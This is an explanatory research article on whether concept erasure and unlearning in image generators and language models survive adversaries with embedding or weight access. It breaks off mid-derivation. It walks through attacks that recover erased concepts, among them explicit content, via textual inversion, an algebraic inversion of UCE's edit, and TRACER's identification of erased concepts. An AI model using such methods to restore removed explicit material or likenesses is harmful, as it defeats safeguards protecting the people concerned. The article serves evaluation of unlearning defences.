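# Does Unlearning in One Model Component Survive an Adversary with Embedding Access?

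## How models built from parts work, and what unlearning changes

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain knowledge, such as the contents of a private document or the style of a particular painter. For image generators, researchers usually call it concept erasure. Many image generators consist of components that developers can train and replace separately. In a typical one, a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and a denoiser, guided by those numbers, turns random noise into a picture step by step. Most erasure methods change only the denoiser, and researchers mostly check the result by typing ordinary prompts. But a person who has downloaded the model also has embedding access, the ability to feed chosen numbers straight into the model in place of words. Whether that person can recover an erased concept depends on where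 in the model the knowledge is stored and which of those places the edit changed.

### From a prompt to a picture

Much erasure research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, run it and alter it. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the latent diffusion design it follows. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, whose training notes also cover version 1.4, the developers used a pretrained text encoder and kept it fixed while they trained the denoiser. The text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders (one for text, one for images) trained to represent a picture and its caption with similar numbers.

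Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, traces the prompt "A picture of a puppy" through Stable Diffusion. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 49,408. "Puppy" is number 6829. A lookup table gives each token its token embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and the text encoder adds a second list that marks the token's position. The encoder's transformer layers then mix information between positions and output 77 new vectors of 768 numbers each. The denoiser receives only these output embeddings, not the token embeddings that went into the encoder.

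The prompt is always encoded as 77 vectors, however short it is. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) sorts them into a start marker, the words of the prompt, an end marker, and padding, which in version 1.4 repeats the end marker. Each position takes in information from the positions before it, so the end marker and the padding contain a summary of the whole prompt. This summary mattered more than the word vectors in tests on 458 prompts for which the model reproduces a training image. Kim and No got nearly the same pictures after blanking out the word vectors, but the pictures were badly degraded when they kept only the word vectors.

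Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *MACE* that the same leakage occurs with an ordinary prompt as well as with memorised ones. They replaced the output vector for "puppy" with the end marker's vector, and the model still drew a puppy. No single vector holds the concept, which is a problem for any method that targets the word.

The denoiser works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, rather than on pixels. The third component, an autoencoder, compresses a 512 × 512 colour image into a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, 48 times fewer than in the original. Generation starts from a latent of pure random noise. At each step, the denoiser (in this model a U-Net, a network that shrinks and re-expands its input) predicts the noise in the current latent, and the sampler removes some of it. After a few dozen steps, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into an image.

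The prompt gets in through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser, which compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c .$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's internal representation of the partly denoised image, $c$ is the set of 77 text vectors, $d$ is the length of each query and key, and the three $W$ matrices are learned. Each image patch produces a query, and each text position produces a key and a value. The better a query matches a key, the more that position's value contributes to the patch. The prompt affects the image only through $W_K$ and $W_V$.

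Training fits in one line:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Training compresses an image to a latent $z$, picks a random step $t$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to get the noisy latent $z_t$. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, receives $z_t$, the step number and the caption's vectors $c$, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error, averaged over images, captions, noise and steps (written $\mathbb{E}$). Rombach and colleagues trained a text encoder jointly with the denoiser under this loss. Stable Diffusion's developers did not, so its text encoder and denoiser learned whatever they encode about puppies in separate training runs, on separate data.

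One more formula is useful because an erasure method turns it upside down. During generation the sampler runs the denoiser twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right].$$

This is classifier-free guidance. With $\alpha$ above 1 (the Calvin notebook uses 7.5) the image follows the prompt more closely.

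### Language models and models that take images

A language model has a similar front end. A lookup table turns each input token into a vector called an embedding, and a stack of transformer layers takes only these vectors as input and predicts the next token.

In a vision-language model, a picture reaches the language model as a sequence of embeddings that need not match any word. In LLaVA, an influential early design described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into feature vectors, and a trained matrix converts those into vectors of the same length as the language model's word embeddings. According to the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the language model then receives the image vectors and word embeddings as one sequence and generates its answer from it.

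### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning is formally defined in terms of training data. Let $D$ be the training set and $F$ the forget set, the part whose influence should be removed. Exact unlearning produces a model statistically indistinguishable from one trained on $D$ without $F$. The obvious method, as *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out, is to retrain from scratch without $F$, which makes no use of the existing model. Other exact methods need less computation. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes SISA, which splits the data into shards and trains a separate submodel on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only the submodels that saw the deleted data. A single large diffusion model has no such shards, so retraining it would mean repeating the full training run, which CompVis puts at 150,000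 hours on A100 GPUs for Stable Diffusion.

Approximate unlearning starts from the trained weights and modifies them. Under the formal definition, the result should lie within a stated distance of the retrained model. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning" for language models, and it insists on both that comparison and a precisely specified forget set. Concept erasure has neither, and Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) say in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that theirs is a different problem, since a model may have learned a visual concept from a large and unknown part of its data.

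Retraining is still the right baseline, but *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) stresses that a retrained model may get some forgotten examples right through generalisation. The formal definition therefore covers only the extra knowledge that came from training on those examples. A generator that never saw a garbage truck might draw something close to one from its knowledge of trucks. Filtering is also imperfect. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained it on data filtered to exclude explicit images, but Gandikota and colleagues still counted 417 explicit images in its outputs for 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

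### Two erasure methods and the weights they touch

The method of Gandikota and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, needs only the name of the concept. The aim is a model whose probability for an image $x$ equals the original model's probability divided by $P(c\mid x)^{\eta}$, where $P(c\mid x)$ is how likely the original model makes it that $x$ shows concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength. Bayes' rule turns $P(c\mid x)$ into a comparison between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. In terms of predicted noise the target becomes

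$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right],$$

where $\theta^*$ are the original weights, kept frozen, and $\theta$ the weights under training. This is guidance with the sign reversed. At $\eta=1$ the edited denoiser, given the concept's name, should predict the mirror image of what the original would have predicted, reflected through the empty-prompt prediction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write out the corresponding loss, which is the squared distance between the two sides. The training images are half-denoised pictures that the model under training generates from the concept's name.

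ESD has two variants, and neither changes the text encoder. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights, through which the prompt influences the image. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for artistic styles because it acts mainly when the prompt names the artist. ESD-u trains the denoiser's other weights and weakens the concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. They prefer this variant for objects.

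Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, does without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat erasure as a least-squares problem on $W_K$ and $W_V$. Write $W^{\text{old}}$ for either matrix, $E$ for the text embeddings to erase and $P$ for those to preserve. Each erased embedding $c_i$ gets a target output $v_i^*=W^{\text{old}}c_*$, where $c_*$ is something bland; for a painter's name it might be "art". The new matrix minimises

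$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2,$$

and the minimum has an exact formula:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)M^{-1},\qquad M=\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}.$$

The computation takes less than a minute and makes a narrow change. With a single erased embedding $c$ and target $v^*$, the edited matrix differs from $W^{\text{old}}$ by $(v^*-W^{\text{old}}c)\,c^{\top}M^{-1}$, a matrix of rank one. The edit shifts the output for any other embedding $e$ along one fixed direction, scaled by $c^{\top}M^{-1}e$. Where that factor is zero, the output for $e$ is unchanged. Only an experiment can show whether any such $e$ draws the painter's style.

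Both methods are still in use. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD-x and UCE as baselines, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE can be applied to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. However, UCE does not always work well. In *Empty SPACE*, Novello and Tonello (2026) tried to use it to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion XL, which has 340 million key and value weights, compared with 19 million in version 1.5. A CLIP-based classifier still recognised the style in 86% of the images, down from 100%.

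### How researchers check an erasure

The usual test is to generate images from ordinary prompts and check them for the concept with a classifier or detector. For objects, Gandikota and colleagues made ten ESD-u models, each with one ImageNet class erased, and generated 500 images per class from the prompt "an image of a [class name]". ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, recognised the erased class in an average of 78.2% of images from the original model and 12.6% after erasure. French horns fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, but churches only fell from 73.8% to 54.2%. Judging from the images, churches were still recognised because the edit had removed the crosses but left the buildings.

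In the test of style removal, thirteen participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image came from the same artist as five genuine works. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21, and those made after ESD-x averaged 1.12. Genuine works by the artist scored only 3.85, so the practical maximum was below 5.

An erasure that wrecked the model would also pass such tests, so papers report how much quality the model retains, usually with two numbers computed on everyday captions from the COCO photo collection. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much the generated images look like photographs in general. It runs real and generated images through an image-recognition network, fits a bell curve to each set of features, and measures the distance between the two curves; lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its caption, based on how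 closely their CLIP embeddings point in the same direction; higher is better. CLIP scores cannot be compared directly between papers. The ESD paper reports 0.1592 for unedited Stable Diffusion and the UCE paper reports 31.32, although their FIDs for it agree almost exactly (14.50 and 14.49).

These metrics detect general damage well but local damage poorly. With UCE, erasing 100 artists at once left FID at 15.09, while erasing 500 raised it to 72.40 and cut the CLIP score to 21.06. In the ESD object test, the classifier's accuracy on the nine classes not targeted for erasure fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. The metrics could easily miss this kind of loss because COCO captions would rarely mention a tench or a chain saw.

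A good result on the erased concept itself is harder to interpret. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between methods that remove the influence of training data from a model's parameters and methods that suppress outputs. *SoK* (2025) makes much the same distinction for language models and adds that true removal often requires modifying all the parameters. ESD and UCE don't fit neatly into either group, because they change parameters, but only to alter what the denoiser does when it receives the concept's name.

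Suppression and removal are easier to test when defined by behaviour. Suppression stops a concept from appearing on some inputs. Removal means that no input produces the concept more easily than it would in a reference model, a comparable model that never learned it. Gandikota and colleagues claimed something close to removal for ESD, writing that a user could not circumvent it even with access to the weights. However, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) reports recovering erased concepts from both ESD and UCE models using newly learned word embeddings.

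Ordinary prompts cover very little of what the denoiser can accept. A prompt is at most 75 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, while the denoiser accepts any 77 × 768 array of numbers (59,136 in all). The French horn test tried only one setting of those numbers, which leaves open whether the edit removed the French horn from the model or only suppressed it at that setting.

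## Where an adversary with the weights can enter

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) classifies erasure methods for image generators by what they edit, from the denoiser's cross-attention layers to the CLIP text encoder. What an adversary can still do depends on whether the method edited the denoiser or the text encoder.

Write the model as $M=G\circ\tau$. The text encoder $\tau$ turns a prompt $p$ into an embedding $z$ (here the whole 77 × 768 array). The generator $G$, meaning the denoiser and the image decoder together, turns $z$ and some random noise into a picture. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, use this decomposition to justify erasing concepts in the text encoder alone. For a given concept, let

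$$h(z)=\Pr[\,G(z)\text{ shows the concept}\,],$$

where the probability is over the random noise. Somebody who types $p$ gets the concept with probability $h(\tau(p))$. The function $h$ depends on $G$ and on whatever classifier judges the pictures, and not on $\tau$ at all. Editing the text encoder therefore changes which embedding a prompt leads to, but any embedding that produced the concept before the edit produces it just as often afterwards.

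### Two small examples

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, $z=(z_1,z_2)$, and the chance of getting a church were

$$h(z)=\sigma(8z_1-4),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The text encoder puts "church" at (1, 0) and "building" at (0, 1). Typing "church" gives $\sigma(4)=0.98$, and typing "building" gives $\sigma(-4)=0.02$. Editing the encoder so that "church" also goes to (0, 1) lowers the score for that word to 0.02, and a test with ordinary prompts would count the erasure as a success. But anyone who can feed (1, 0) directly to the generator still gets 0.98.

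Finding (1, 0) isn't hard. If the original text encoder is public, as CLIP's is, the adversary can run the word "church" through it and copy the output. Otherwise the adversary can start an optimiser from "building", at (0, 1), and have it increase $h$. The slope of $h$ along $z_1$ there is about 0.14, which is small but in the right direction, so the optimiser will reach a church.

Editing the generator does change $h$, so it can do more. How much more depends on how the generator reads the concept from the embedding. In a simpler model, the concept's score is $r\cdot z$, with the readout $r=(0.8,0.6)$, so the old input (1, 0) scores 0.8. An edit then projects out the direction (1, 0), so the generator discards $z_1$ before doing anything else. The score becomes $0.6\,z_2$, and the old input scores 0. But the edit only affects $z_1$, so the input (0, 1.5) still scores 0.9, which is higher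 than the old input's original 0.8.

This trick works only if the edit leaves some of the readout in place. Projecting out a unit direction $u$ leaves the readout $r-(r\cdot u)\,u$, which is zero only if $r$ lay wholly along $u$. With $r=(1,0)$, the same edit would have brought the score to 0 for every possible embedding. The trick also depends on how long the adversary's embeddings can be. If they were limited to length 1 or less, the edit would lower the best score from 1.0, at (0.8, 0.6), to 0.6, at (0, 1), which would weaken the concept without removing it.

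A real denoiser isn't linear and nobody knows its readout for "church", but for UCE, the method that edits the key and value matrices by formula, the algebra goes a long way. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write its solution in the form

$$W^{\text{new}}=W^{\text{old}}\,T,$$

where $T$ depends only on the embeddings to erase, the embeddings to preserve and the bland replacements. So $T$ is the same for every key and value matrix in the denoiser. Their version of the formula includes a term that keeps the matrices close to their old values, and with it $T$ has an inverse except by coincidence. Let $c$ be the erased embedding and feed the edited model $c'=T^{-1}c$ instead. Then

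$$W^{\text{new}}c'=W^{\text{old}}\,T\,T^{-1}c=W^{\text{old}}c$$

in every cross-attention layer at once. Since the prompt has no other way into the picture, the edited denoiser given $T^{-1}z$ behaves exactly as the original did given $z$, provided the adversary corrects the empty prompt's vectors in the same way. UCE takes away less than the projection in the toy example, which at least deleted one coordinate. It relabels the denoiser's inputs and leaves everything reachable under a new label. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* had concluded from experiments that the erasure methods of 2023 were probably just filtering inputs, and for UCE that description is close to literally true.

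Gong and colleagues look for the substitute embedding by least squares, minimising

$$\sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert_2^2$$

over all the key and value matrices $W_i$. When they fed the answer to a UCE model edited to erase explicit content, the content came back. They use the result for defence: find the substitute, erase that as well, and repeat. But erasing the substitute outright badly damaged pictures of unrelated things, and they had to add a penalty that keeps $c'$ small. The toy model has the same problem. Projecting out (0, 1) as well would certainly bring the concept's score to 0, but it would also leave the generator unable to read anything else from its input.

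A concept can also be stored on both sides of the split. In a language model, $\tau$ is roughly the table of token embeddings and $G$ is the stack of layers above it. According to *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), existing erasure methods concentrate on the feed-forward layers and overlook knowledge of the concept in the token embeddings. In tests on 18 concepts, adding embedding edits to these methods reduced the accuracy that models regained through retraining by up to 33%.

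### Average risk and worst case

A standard erasure test estimates an average. Farashah and colleagues define the concept risk of an edited model $M'$ as

$$\mathcal{R}_{P}(M')=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P}\big[h'(\tau'(p))\big],$$

where $P$ is some distribution of prompts, and $h'$ and $\tau'$ belong to the edited model. The 0.4% for French horns was an estimate of this kind, with $P$ consisting of a single prompt. The worst case is

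$$\mathcal{R}_{\max}(M')=\sup_{z\in Z}h'(z),$$

where $Z$ is the set of all embeddings that the adversary can get into the generator. The two can be very far apart. If one prompt in ten thousand always draws a French horn and the others never do, the average risk is 0.01% and the worst case is 100%.

Whether the average or the worst case matters depends on the claim. A company that promises that its customers will rarely see a French horn needs a low average over prompts like the ones they type. A claim that the knowledge was removed covers every input, so testing it requires comparing the model's worst case with that of a reference model under an equally thorough search. A high worst case alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still in the weights, since a strong enough search might have supplied it.

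Nobody can compute the worst case for a real denoiser. Any search gives only a lower bound, so a successful search shows that an erased concept is still reachable, but a failed one may only mean that the search was too weak. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), searches over embeddings and over tokens brought erased concepts back from UCE and ESD-x models with high classifier accuracy. The same searches mostly failed against three other methods, including STEREO, which was designed to resist adversarial prompts. That is good evidence that those three did more than UCE and ESD-x, but it doesn't establish that no embedding can bring the concepts back.

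### Four levels of access

The size of the set $Z$ depends on what the adversary can access. It is smallest when the adversary has only the access any customer has to a hosted service that accepts only text. $Z$ then contains just the embeddings that the text encoder can produce, though the vocabulary and length limit still allow about $10^{352}$ full-length prompts. The provider can also screen prompts before they reach the model and pictures before they reach the customer, which makes the service as a whole harder to attack than the model inside it.

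Some services accept more than text. A personalisation feature might take a custom token embedding that the customer has learned from a few photographs, which opens the token-embedding route. An editing feature takes a picture, which opens the starting-latent route, because a technique called inversion runs the denoising process backwards to find the noisy latent from which the model would regenerate that picture. These users are also ordinary customers, who can't compute anything on the edited model directly. But if it descends from a public model, they can prepare their inputs on the public model and hope they work on the edited one. A chat service built on a vision-language model gives customers similar, indirect control over the language model's input embeddings through the pictures they upload.

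With open weights, every route is available. Anyone with the download and a suitable graphics card can set $z$ to anything and compute how each of its numbers should change to make the concept more likely. Researchers usually require the weights to stay fixed, so that an attack can't simply teach the model the concept again. The searches in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* use only the edited model's existing components, and *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) describes similar attacks, which optimise embeddings, on open language models. Farashah and colleagues also limit their threat model to adversaries who change inputs.

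Keeping the weights fixed is useful for measurement, but an adversary has no reason to do so. Anyone who can download the weights can also change them, by fine-tuning or by replacing a component. In the church example, an adversary could put the original text encoder back, and the word "church" would work again without any search. Testing against an adversary who keeps the weights fixed is therefore different from testing against one who changes them.

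Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, measured how often the different inputs produce an erased object. They erased objects such as airplanes and trucks from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler (which trains against adversarial prompts), then used an object detector to count how many pictures still contained the object. With ordinary prompts, the detector found the object in 96.1% of the unedited model's pictures.

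| Input to the edited model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embeddings learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, learned from slightly noisy pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | slightly above 12.4% |
| Embeddings learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latents inverted on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
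| Latents inverted on the edited model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The adversarial prompts came from Ring-A-Bell, a tool that needs no access to the model under attack, so ESD already does badly against a customer who can only type prompts. Receler does well against everything in the upper half of the table. Its training doesn't protect it against embeddings learned on the edited model itself, where the rate is nearly four times that for ordinary prompts, and it protects even less against inverted latents. A good result at one level of access therefore doesn't carry over to the next. The latent figures should be read with some caution, because each starting latent was made from a picture of the object and may itself have supplied the object.

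Weng and colleagues call access to the edited model's weights "rarely realistic". That is fair for a hosted service but wrong for an open-weight release, since everyone has the weights. Even a hosted service can give a customer the setting in the last row without exposing the weights, if its editing feature uses the edited model to perform inversion on the customer's behalf.

### Working out which concept is missing

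All of these attacks assume the adversary knows what was erased. A publisher may not say, and because the model can draw thousands of things, the adversary wouldn't know which to look for. The list of erased concepts can also be sensitive, for example when it names people who asked for their likenesses to be removed.

Keeping the list secret offers little protection if the original model is public. When UCE erases a single embedding $c$, every row of the difference between the new and old matrices is a multiple of $c^{\top}M^{-1}$, where $M$ is the matrix from UCE's formula. An adversary who subtracts the old matrices from the new ones therefore gets the erased embedding, distorted by $M^{-1}$, and then has to find the word that fits it.

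Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, turn this idea into a general method called TRACER. Their adversary has the base weights, the edited weights and a list of candidate words, and knows neither the erasure method nor the number of erased concepts. TRACER first computes the difference $\Delta W$ for every matrix that changed. It then forms $\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W$, whose leading directions are the inputs to which the edit responds most strongly, and combines these matrices into a footprint $F$. Next it runs each candidate word through the network in neutral phrases such as "a photo of a church", and corrects for directions that all words share. A set $S$ of candidates then gets the score

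$$\phi(S)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_S F P_S)}{\operatorname{tr}(F)},$$

where $P_S$ projects onto the space that the candidates' vectors span and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is the share of the footprint that the candidates account for. TRACER adds one word at a time, always the one that explains most of what remains, until it has chosen 96. Along the way it records how clearly the best remaining word stands out from the others. It then cuts the list where that lead drops sharply, and the number of words it keeps is its estimate of how many concepts the publisher erased. Where the edited matrices receive image features instead of text, TRACER keeps separate footprints and combines the scores.

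Deng and colleagues counted a success only if the method named every erased concept and no others. For objects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, it succeeded on every UCE model, including those with 20 erased concepts. On ESD models, it succeeded every time with one or three erased concepts and 94% of the time with five. For artistic styles, the only result below 100% was 92%, for ESD models with ten erased styles. The method also identified the erased concept in tests of Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained defence, which edits the text encoder. The search takes seconds because it generates no images.

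The erased concept is much harder to identify from behaviour. Deng and colleagues also generated pictures of 1,000 candidate concepts with both models and ranked the candidates by how much each had faded. Given the number of concepts to look for, this method found the target in 82% of ESD models with one erased concept, but only 16.2% of the targets in models with five. Erasing one object often weakens others, and it is hard to tell from the pictures which loss the publisher intended. TRACER found all the targets in the same comparison.

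TRACER needs the base model and can identify an erased concept only if it is on the word list, although Deng and colleagues compiled a list of 73,406 entries and timed the search on up to 70,000. They left out faces because the erasure methods they tried on them also degraded pictures of things that were not meant to be erased. They also assume that the released model differs from the base model only by the erasure. If the publisher later fine-tuned the model for other purposes, the difference would include those changes too. An adversary who has the base model can already generate whatever the publisher erased, so they gain only knowledge of what the publisher chose to erase.

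Language models leak in similar ways. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tested four unlearning methods on 258 models and identified examples from the forget set with up to 99% accuracy. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used the main directions of a weight difference to flag 91% of completions about Harry Potter from a model that had unlearned the books. The same directions also turned up Harry Potter conversations in an open-ended audit. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) detected unlearning with over 90% accuracy from a model's outputs alone, even from answers on unrelated subjects, though this doesn't reveal which content was unlearned.

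Access to the model from before the edit makes the leak worse. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) reports that a user who compares outputs from before and after unlearning can confidently infer whether a text was unlearned, and that an adversary with both sets of weights could reconstruct unlearned texts with more than 80% accuracy. Retraining from scratch, the usual gold standard, doesn't prevent this. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts the deleted data from an exactly unlearned language model when the adversary can also query the earlier model, as anyone can once the developer has released its weights.

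## Recovering erased concepts from an edited denoiser with textual inversion

An adversary who has the weights and knows which concept was erased still needs an embedding that recovers it. For an edited denoiser, the usual way to find one is textual inversion, a technique from image personalisation. Given a few pictures of the concept, it searches for the embedding of a new "word" that makes the model generate that concept.

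### Learning a word from pictures

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced textual inversion for people who want pictures of something that is hard to describe in a prompt, such as their own cat or a favourite toy. The user supplies three to five photographs. The method adds a placeholder word $S_*$ to the vocabulary and looks for the token embedding $v$ with which sentences like "A photo of $S_*$" reproduce what the photographs show. All the model's weights stay fixed. The optimiser solves

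$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{z,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y,v))\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $y$ is a neutral sentence containing the placeholder and $c(y,v)$ is the text encoder's output when the placeholder has embedding $v$. This is the denoiser's own training loss, except that the only thing free to change is $v$, which in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers. At each step, the optimiser adds noise to one of the photographs and has the denoiser predict that noise. It then works backwards through the denoiser and the text encoder to see how each number in $v$ should change to make the prediction better. The user can afterwards type $S_*$ like any other word and ask for the cat on a beach or in an oil painting.

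To test whether a concept such as churches has been erased, a researcher runs textual inversion on the edited model with photographs of churches. If prompts containing the learned word produce churches, the model can still generate them from at least one embedding. The search is much narrower than full embedding access allows, because it adjusts 768 numbers instead of 59,136 and every candidate must pass through the text encoder. A failed search therefore leaves most of the denoiser's possible inputs untested.

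A successful search isn't straightforward to interpret either, because the photographs guide the optimiser and the learned embedding can carry some of what they show into the model. Gal and colleagues designed textual inversion to make a model draw particular things it had never seen, such as a skull-shaped mug and a patterned teapot.

### Seven erasure methods under the same attack

This way of testing erasure comes from *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, in which Pham, Marshall and colleagues attacked all seven erasure methods they could find for Stable Diffusion up to September 2023. Their adversary has the edited model's weights but can't change them, knows the erasure method, can collect pictures of the concept from an image search, and has moderate computing power.

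Five of the seven methods change the denoiser. Besides ESD and UCE, these are Forget-Me-Not, which trains the denoiser to attend less to the concept's name, and Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia, which train it to generate something else when given that name. When the concept was an object, Pham and colleagues used kangaroos as the replacement. The other two methods, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, leave the weights unchanged and steer the sampler away from the concept during generation.

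For each of ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 classified 500 images from each edited model, generated first with the ordinary name in the prompt and then with the learned word. Averaged over the seven methods, accuracy rose from 9.9% to 57.9%. For two film actors, a celebrity detector's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 67.1%. In a style test like the one Gandikota and colleagues used for ESD, the average rating from fifty participants rose from 1.31 to 3.7 out of 5, which was higher than the rating for the unedited model's imitations.

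The object average combines two kinds of method. For the two steering methods, accuracy after the attack was about 78%, the same as for unedited Stable Diffusion, as expected since these methods don't change its weights. For the five methods that do change the weights, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 50.0%, so the attack recovered a great deal but not everything. Results for individual objects vary enormously. The table gives the classifier's accuracy before and after the attack.

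| Object | Unedited model | ESD | UCE | Ablating Concepts | Forget-Me-Not | Selective Amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 96.2% | 0.0 → 94.2% | 1.6 → 94.2% | 0.0 → 92.4% | 2.0 → 93.4% | 22.6 → 78.6% |
| French horn | 99.3% | 0.0 → 81.6% | 0.4 → 99.4% | 0.0 → 66.6% | 0.0 → 59.0% | 0.2 → 87.0% |
| Church | 79.6% | 0.8 → 87.4% | 10.0 → 82.2% | 0.4 → 72.6% | 0.0 → 0.0% | 56.2 → 65.6% |
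| Golf ball | 96.2% | 0.0 → 28.6% | 0.2 → 18.6% | 0.0 → 28.4% | 22.6 → 74.4% | 3.0 → 49.0% |
| English springer | 93.6% | 0.2 → 48.2% | 0.0 → 69.6% | 0.0 → 32.6% | 0.0 → 0.0% | 0.0 → 8.2% |
| Cassette player | 6.4% | 0.2 → 6.2% | 0.0 → 2.8% | 0.0 → 4.2% | 0.2 → 8.8% | 0.6 → 6.2% |

Textual inversion brings back the French horn in 81.6% of pictures, although ordinary prompts had suggested it was ESD's cleanest erasure. It brings back the cassette player in only 6.2%, but that is nearly full recovery, because the classifier recognised a cassette player in only 6.4% of pictures from the unedited model. For churches, the learned word did better on the ESD model than the real word did on the unedited one. An optimised word can be a better prompt than the English one, so a fair baseline would be a word learned in the same way on the unedited model.

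### Methods that only steer the sampler

Ordinary textual inversion didn't work against Negative Prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with the name of the unwanted concept so that the sampler moves away from it. Textual inversion uses only the denoiser's own predictions, which Negative Prompt doesn't change. If the unwanted concept is churches, textual inversion finds a word that means "church", but the sampler then steers away from churches.

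Pham and colleagues changed the objective to cover the sampler as well. They search for a word whose guided prediction, with the negative prompt in place, equals the prediction that ordinary guidance would have given for the erased concept, so the learned word has to compensate for the steering. Safe Latent Diffusion is harder to attack because its correction at each step depends on the corrections at earlier steps. Tracking all of them took too much memory, so they approximated them from a subset of steps. Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting was the hardest of all to circumvent, but it could also change a picture's content entirely.

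An adversary with open weights does not need this attack, because they can run the sampler without the steering. The attack would matter more against a hosted service that applies the steering itself and accepts customers' embeddings.

### The input-filtering explanation

Pham and colleagues suspected from the start that the erasure methods were doing "some form of *input filtering*". If so, the edited model treats the concept's name and related prompts differently but still draws the concept when given some other embedding.

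Their most interesting evidence is that the learned words transfer to the original model. They took words learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased, used them in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and got Van Gogh's style. If such a word worked only because of a quirk in the edited weights, we wouldn't expect it to produce the style in the original model.

Pham and colleagues showed this for only one style, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, found the same for more concepts and erasure methods. In every case, embeddings learned on the edited models produced the erased concept in the original model more than 80% of the time.

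For UCE, algebra points the same way. Suppose it has erased a single embedding $c$ by mapping it to a bland replacement $c_*$. The substitute $c'=T^{-1}c$, which the edited denoiser handles exactly as the original handled $c$, works out as

$$c'=c+s\,(c-c_*),\qquad s=\frac{c^{\top}M^{-1}c}{1-c^{\top}M^{-1}c+c^{\top}M^{-1}c_*}.$$

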